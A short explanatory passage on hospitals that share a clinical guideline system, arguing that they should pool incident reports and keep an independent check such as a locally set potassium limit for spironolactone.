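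Hospitals that share a model but not their incident reports take on the main danger of common systems and lose much of this benefit. Suppose the 20 hospitals share a fault, and each investigates only after three similar harms. If they keep their reports to themselves, up to 60 patients could be harmed before every hospital has acted, whereas if they pool their reports and respond promptly, all 20 could act after the third harm across the group.

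For the most dangerous choices, a hospital can keep one check that doesn't depend on the shared guideline. For example, its clinicians could set a potassium limit for spironolactone in ordinary code that reads results directly from the laboratory. A limit of 4.5, based on the original evidence, would have blocked the faulty proposals, but a limit copied from version 2.3.0 would have let them all through.
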